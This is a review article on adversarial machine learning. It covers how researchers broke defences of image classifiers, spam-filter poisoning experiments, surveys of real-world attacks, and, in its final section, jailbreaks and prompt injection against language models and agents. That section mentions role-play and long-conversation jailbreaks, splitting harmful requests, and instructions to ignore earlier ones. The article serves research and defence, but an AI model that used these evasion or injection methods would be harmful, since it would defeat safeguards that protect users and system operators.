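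| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each colour value as a series of steps | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Remove fine detail and rebuild the image | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Move the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

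The first defence writes a colour value of 0.66 as 1111110000, where the digits show whether the value exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves every digit unchanged, and because most small changes have no effect, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack uses the real steps to compute the network's output, but calculates the gradient as if each step were a smooth ramp. This gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack over many iterations.

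Random resizing causes a different problem, because a gradient calculated for one random size may not help with the next. The defence's designers had called an attack covering many more of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices at each step, and their attack succeeded on every image.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, and the researchers couldn't reduce its claimed accuracy. Combining it with the step encoding lowered accuracy under the stronger attack from about 50% to 30%, because the combined network had trained against a weak attack.

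The researchers listed five warning signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- An attack that takes one step works better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the gradient works better than one with full access.
- Some attacks fail even with no limit on the changes.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

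They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but others began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this practice and argues that the signs can't form the basis of a conclusive test.

### Adaptive attacks that were still too weak

Athalye and colleagues urged designers to use adaptive attacks, which they defined as attacks built after the defence is complete, using everything known about it. Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

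In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, even though almost all the original papers had tested adaptive attacks. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which values are kept, so the classifier's score jumps and its gradient at any single point is meaningless. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell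 from 13.1% to zero.

Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and measuring how the class scores changed. Its designers had noticed that the scores of attacked images shift more than those of ordinary ones, and they reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. But the larger shift was a property of the attacks they had tried. One standard kind of attack produces images that the classifier labels with unusually high confidence, and another produces images unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector caught at most 17% of these images, and none after the attack also took the noise into account.

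A third defence used so much randomness that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered digits on each attempt. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, and some of those ideas might still help in another form. But they reported on every defence they selected, and all but one of the design teams accepted that the attacks worked (the other did not reply). The attacks used existing techniques, but someone had to work out which part of each defence mattered and choose a suitable objective, which is why Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

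### Checking the attack for errors

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, automated a smaller part of the work. They treat a failed attack as a program that may contain a bug, and they provide a test for each of six common faults:

| Fault | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | It is zero, or calculating it causes an error | Use a smooth substitute for the component responsible |
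| The gradient is unreliable | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, very close to the input | Average over many random variations |
| The program returns the wrong result | An earlier step succeeded but the final one didn't | Keep the best result found |
| The search stops too soon | The loss is still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | It fools a simplified model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence |
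| The search is stuck | It fails even with no limit on the changes | Choose a different objective |

The third fault was a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the four most widely used software libraries for such attacks. The libraries returned the last image they had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Any study that used them could therefore have counted successful attacks as failures and overstated a defence's robustness.

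Pintor and colleagues used the tests to re-evaluate seven defences. They then examined six more models from a widely used benchmark and found that claims about their robustness might be unreliable. They also applied the tests to malware detectors and a speech recognition model. The last two remedies in the table still require human judgement, and an attack that passes all six tests may still be weaker than one that nobody has tried yet.

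Even a bug-free attack may be a poor choice, and papers on new attacks tend to claim that theirs outperforms all the others. AttackBench, a benchmark published in 2025, compares existing attacks. Biggio, who worked on it, says the team tested more than 100 implementations in about 1,000 configurations, measuring how well each attack worked and how much computation it needed. A designer can use the rankings to avoid the weakest attacks, which brings the upper bound closer to the true value. But a high-ranking general attack can still miss a weakness specific to a new defence, so the designer also needs an adaptive attack.

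Biggio considers defences of language models harder still to evaluate, because researchers have no clear definition of what a secure language model would be.

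## Whether simulated attackers resemble real ones

Simulated attackers usually know a great deal about the classifier and choose the best change available to them. Much less is known about real attackers, because criminals rarely publish their methods and companies rarely report attacks. People were already arguing about how closely simulated attackers match real ones when Bayesian spam filters were new.

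### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

Between 2002 and 2006, developers of spam filters disagreed about whether spammers could defeat Bayesian filters by adding ordinary words to their messages. They called this "Bayesian poisoning", although researchers would now call much of it evasion. Graham-Cumming observed that each side's answer suited its own product. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said the trick worked. Postini added that it could make a filter block legitimate mail, because a user who reports a padded spam trains the filter to treat the ordinary words in it as signs of spam. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, wrote that such tricks had little if any success, though they still appeared very often in spam. Graham, who had also built a Bayesian filter, argued that spammers couldn't find out which words a personal filter would treat as signs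 of legitimate mail.

Graham-Cumming reviewed the published tests and found that random words had mostly failed to get spam delivered, but carefully chosen words and attacks with feedback had worked. Critics doubted Wittel and Wu's success against SpamBayes because their test messages had few of the header lines that most Bayesian filters rely on. Among the researchers whose studies he reviewed, only Stern, Mason and Shepherd tried to make a filter block legitimate mail. In 2004, they added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so the share that were legitimate at least doubled in each.

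He then tried a new attack, which weakens every spam word at once. Suppose a word occurs in 400 of the 1,000 spams a filter has learned from, or 40%. If a spammer sends 9,000 more spams that each contain only a nonsense word, the share falls to 4%, and the word's log-odds fall by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The filter may also add 2.3 to a message's score because spam has become more common, but it adds this only once, while every spam word in the message loses 2.3.

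Graham-Cumming trained a naive Bayes filter on a public collection of messages and tested it on 10,075 of his own, 3,417 of them spam. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classification as the label. He inserted fake messages among the real ones. Each fake had a genuine spam header, so that the filter always classified it as spam, and a body of eight random letters, such as HLAHEJGE. He ran 11 tests, with between 0 and 100 fakes for each real spam.

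The attack used 341,700 fakes and reduced the share of spam caught from 99.80% to just under 97%. It got 101 real spams delivered, one for about every 3,400 fakes, and also made the filter slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. Deleting rare words from the filter's database, or not retraining the filter on everything, would have stopped the attack.

Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable. Calling it impractical soon looked too optimistic, because the 2008 dictionary attack by Nelson and colleagues needed only 101 emails. But neither experiment shows what spammers did. The padding Graham had found in real spam required no knowledge of the filter.

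### Attackers who guess

At a Dagstuhl seminar on the security of machine learning in July 2022, people from industry made a similar observation about modern systems: "Real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. They found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

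They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how one commercial detector of this kind works. It compares the appearance of a web page with the pages of known brands and calculates a confidence score that the page imitates one of them. It classifies the page as phishing if the score is high and as benign if the score is low. Pages with scores in between go into a queue for human experts.

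In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The vast majority of these phishing pages looked different from anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

Such a queue isn't a random sample of attacks. If an attacker used gradients to move a page far across the decision boundary, the detector would give the page a low confidence and no expert would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about this, and answered their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)" at the end of their conference talk.

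Phishers have to convince people as well as evade detectors. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 participants real phishing pages that had got past the commercial detector's stricter threshold, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, even IT experts, while others were easy to recognise. Most of the hundreds of pages the company supplied were poorly made. Counting every evasion as a successful attack therefore overstates the harm.

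Researchers also tend to attack a single model, whereas a real system may have several layers. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which the first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that use many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker gets little useful feedback from each attempt.

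Counting queries, the usual way to measure the resources an attacker needs, can also mislead. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's attack. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

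*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about network intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query. It argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. However, it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues, rather than new data, for the claim that real gradient attacks are lacking, and the conclusion supports its own case for avoiding resource-intensive defences.

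### What a worst-case test can bound

Researchers who simulate attacks with gradients don't necessarily believe that criminals use them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives defence against an actual attacker as only one of three common reasons to test robustness. The others are to find out how a system behaves in the worst case and to measure progress towards human abilities, since people cope far better with adversarial changes to inputs.

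A test that finds the worst change within some limit bounds the damage anyone can do within that limit, by any method. Guessing can find the same weakness as calculation if the attacker makes enough attempts. Suppose a spammer adds two words to the toy stock tip from a list of 1,000, of which only "campus" and "university" affect the score. A spammer who knows the weights succeeds at once, while one who picks pairs at random has a 1 in 499,500 chance with each message but can expect about two successes in a million messages. If the spammer can see which message got through, they can use the same pair in every later one.

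*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection about gradients in a similar way. Its attack uses the gradient to pick promising changes and then tries many of them. An attacker without gradients could run much the same search on random changes. Biggio reports a gradient-free attack that inserts sections of harmless programs into Windows malware and keeps the versions that work best. This attack evaded some commercial antivirus products as well as research detectors.

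The bound applies only to the changes that the test allows. A guarantee about small variations on known pages doesn't cover a phishing page that resembles nothing in the training data. Gilmer and colleagues had made the same complaint about distance limits for images. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the standard attacker model applies to deployed systems, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

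Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. This makes sense as long as low-effort attacks remain the main problem. Once a defence blocks them, attackers have a reason to put more effort into better ones, much as spammers turned to images when text filters improved.

### What practitioners report

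*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft team's interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Ten organisations thought poisoning was the attack that would affect them most, six chose the theft of a model, and two chose adversarial examples. The interviewers thought the fear of poisoning might come partly from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive messages. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28.

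The interviews recorded fears rather than attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes, but few of them described an attack on machine learning:

| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
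| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even some of the first five reports are doubtful. Two of the evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third was about job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. A paid labeller may have a reason to mislabel data, unlike the owner of a personal spam filter.

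The survey can't give a reliable rate of attacks, because respondents could report only the attacks they had noticed. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) therefore asked instead how much access outsiders had. Of 271 practitioners, only 4.1% worked on a system that gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. Another type of attack, black-box evasion, was possible with the access outsiders had in 34.6% of cases, and outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6%.

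The researchers also compared the number of queries that systems allowed with the number that published black-box evasion attacks needed:

| Queries | Practitioners whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – |
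| No answer | 19% | – |

Most of the attacks need a number of queries in a range where few systems set their limit. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000. About a quarter of the practitioners allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for ten of the 11 attacks.

Poisoning research was less realistic. Of 16 papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, whereas most practitioners took either very little or a large share of their data from public sources. But nearly half of the practitioners started from a model someone else had trained, so its supplier could have planted a backdoor without altering their data. Grosse and colleagues caution that practitioners could report only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher.

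### What incident records count

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and counted just 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from neglecting ordinary security and privacy practices.

Other collections are far larger. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine of them, with figures updated to June 2025. The OECD's database had over 4,500 entries and the AI Incident Database over 1,000, but both include ethical problems and the use of AI to harm others, which are not attacks on AI. The researchers write that attackers increasingly exploit weaknesses in AI systems, citing evaded malware detectors, copied models and manipulated search engines. But most of the databases draw on research papers and news reports, and only one used anonymous reports from companies. Companies also have a reason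 to withhold details, because a report detailed enough to reproduce an attack may reveal a confidential model or its data.

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes case studies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases described as real, most of them from ATLAS. Academics had staged many of these cases, sometimes against commercial products but without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks.

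ATLAS now makes this distinction. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 edition had 33 case studies and introduced grades for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for instance, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) announced monthly updates, a filter based on these grades and a first rapid report on an emerging incident. The same project added more than 20 case studies, by MITRE's count, and expanded coverage of language models and agents. An undated page by the training organisation EC-Council gives a total of 57 case studies.

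Faster reporting and a wider range of targets could account for much of the growth in recorded attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks go unreported, so the records show that attacks happen but not how often or whether they are becoming more frequent.

### Language models and agents

Biggio and Roli's formal attacker searches a set of allowed inputs, Φ, for the one that maximises an objective, G. Φ and G are easy to define for the toy spam filter but much harder to define for a chatbot. Someone attempting a jailbreak has no original message to stay close to, so Φ contains every possible text. G should measure how harmful the chatbot's answer is, but nobody has a formula for harmfulness.

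Biggio said in October 2025 that researchers had spent two decades on toy problems with a clear mathematical formulation, whereas attacks on language models are more realistic but "security is ill-defined". He thinks any model is hard to secure in isolation, though securing one this way may help where inputs have few dimensions and attackers face tight constraints. With companies now deploying agents, he called for research on whole systems, including how they can withstand unforeseen attacks. Tekeste and colleagues also describe a shift from small changes to inputs towards attacks that work through a text's content, a model's tools or a conversation.

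Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they argue that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their group includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had earlier broken many defences of image classifiers.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as an attack on a language model. Asking a model to repeat a harmful text produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. With an image classifier, that would make the exercise pointless, because anyone who can retrain it can ruin its accuracy. What counts as training data has also become unclear, which matters for privacy attacks. A model may be able to summarize the plot of *Harry Potter* because it was trained on reviews and Wikipedia, so the summary doesn't prove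 that its training data included the book.

Finding the worst attack has become harder too. Automated attacks on image classifiers could change pixels gradually, and they found more damaging inputs than people did. With language models, the attacker has to change whole words and replace the real goal with a crude substitute, such as making the answer begin with an offer to help. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do, using methods such as role play and long conversations, while programs tend to produce gibberish. Simulated attackers now look more like real ones in this respect, but designers have lost the automatic search that made worst-case testing possible.

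Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack has produced a harmful answer. Many of these tests count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while still letting through harmful answers that the judge fails to detect. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

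The older attacker model suits prompt injection against agents somewhat better. The attacker's goal can be specific, such as making an agent send an email, and a test can check whether the agent sent it. Rando and colleagues point out that a clear goal solves only part of the problem, because the attacker can still use any text, often can't see the agent's intermediate steps, and may need several exchanges. Realistic test environments are also expensive to build, and handwritten instructions to ignore all earlier ones often work anyway.

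Rando and colleagues also raise an objection to their own position, which is that the problems may only look harder because researchers have stopped simplifying them. Researchers could have invented an artificial version of the problem for language models, such as jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose to study attackers with realistic freedom. The objection is strong because critics of the older research had asked for more realistic attackers.

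Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. An image classifier, by contrast, must answer "guacamole" when shown guacamole but never when shown a cat. The counterargument is that a user can split the request for bomb-making instructions into several questions that each look innocent.

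Others argue that the field has made progress because newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. How much the worst case matters depends on the attacker. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, someone who tries a few ideas by hand will almost certainly fail and may look for an easier target. A program that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and other people can then copy the prompt that worked.

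Rando and colleagues recommend that authors state whether a paper is about a real security problem or about scientific understanding. A demonstration of a real danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure harmfulness precisely. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems where researchers can measure progress, as researchers did with small changes to images. Rando and colleagues see little hope for the broader problem of securing language models if researchers can't make progress on these narrow ones.
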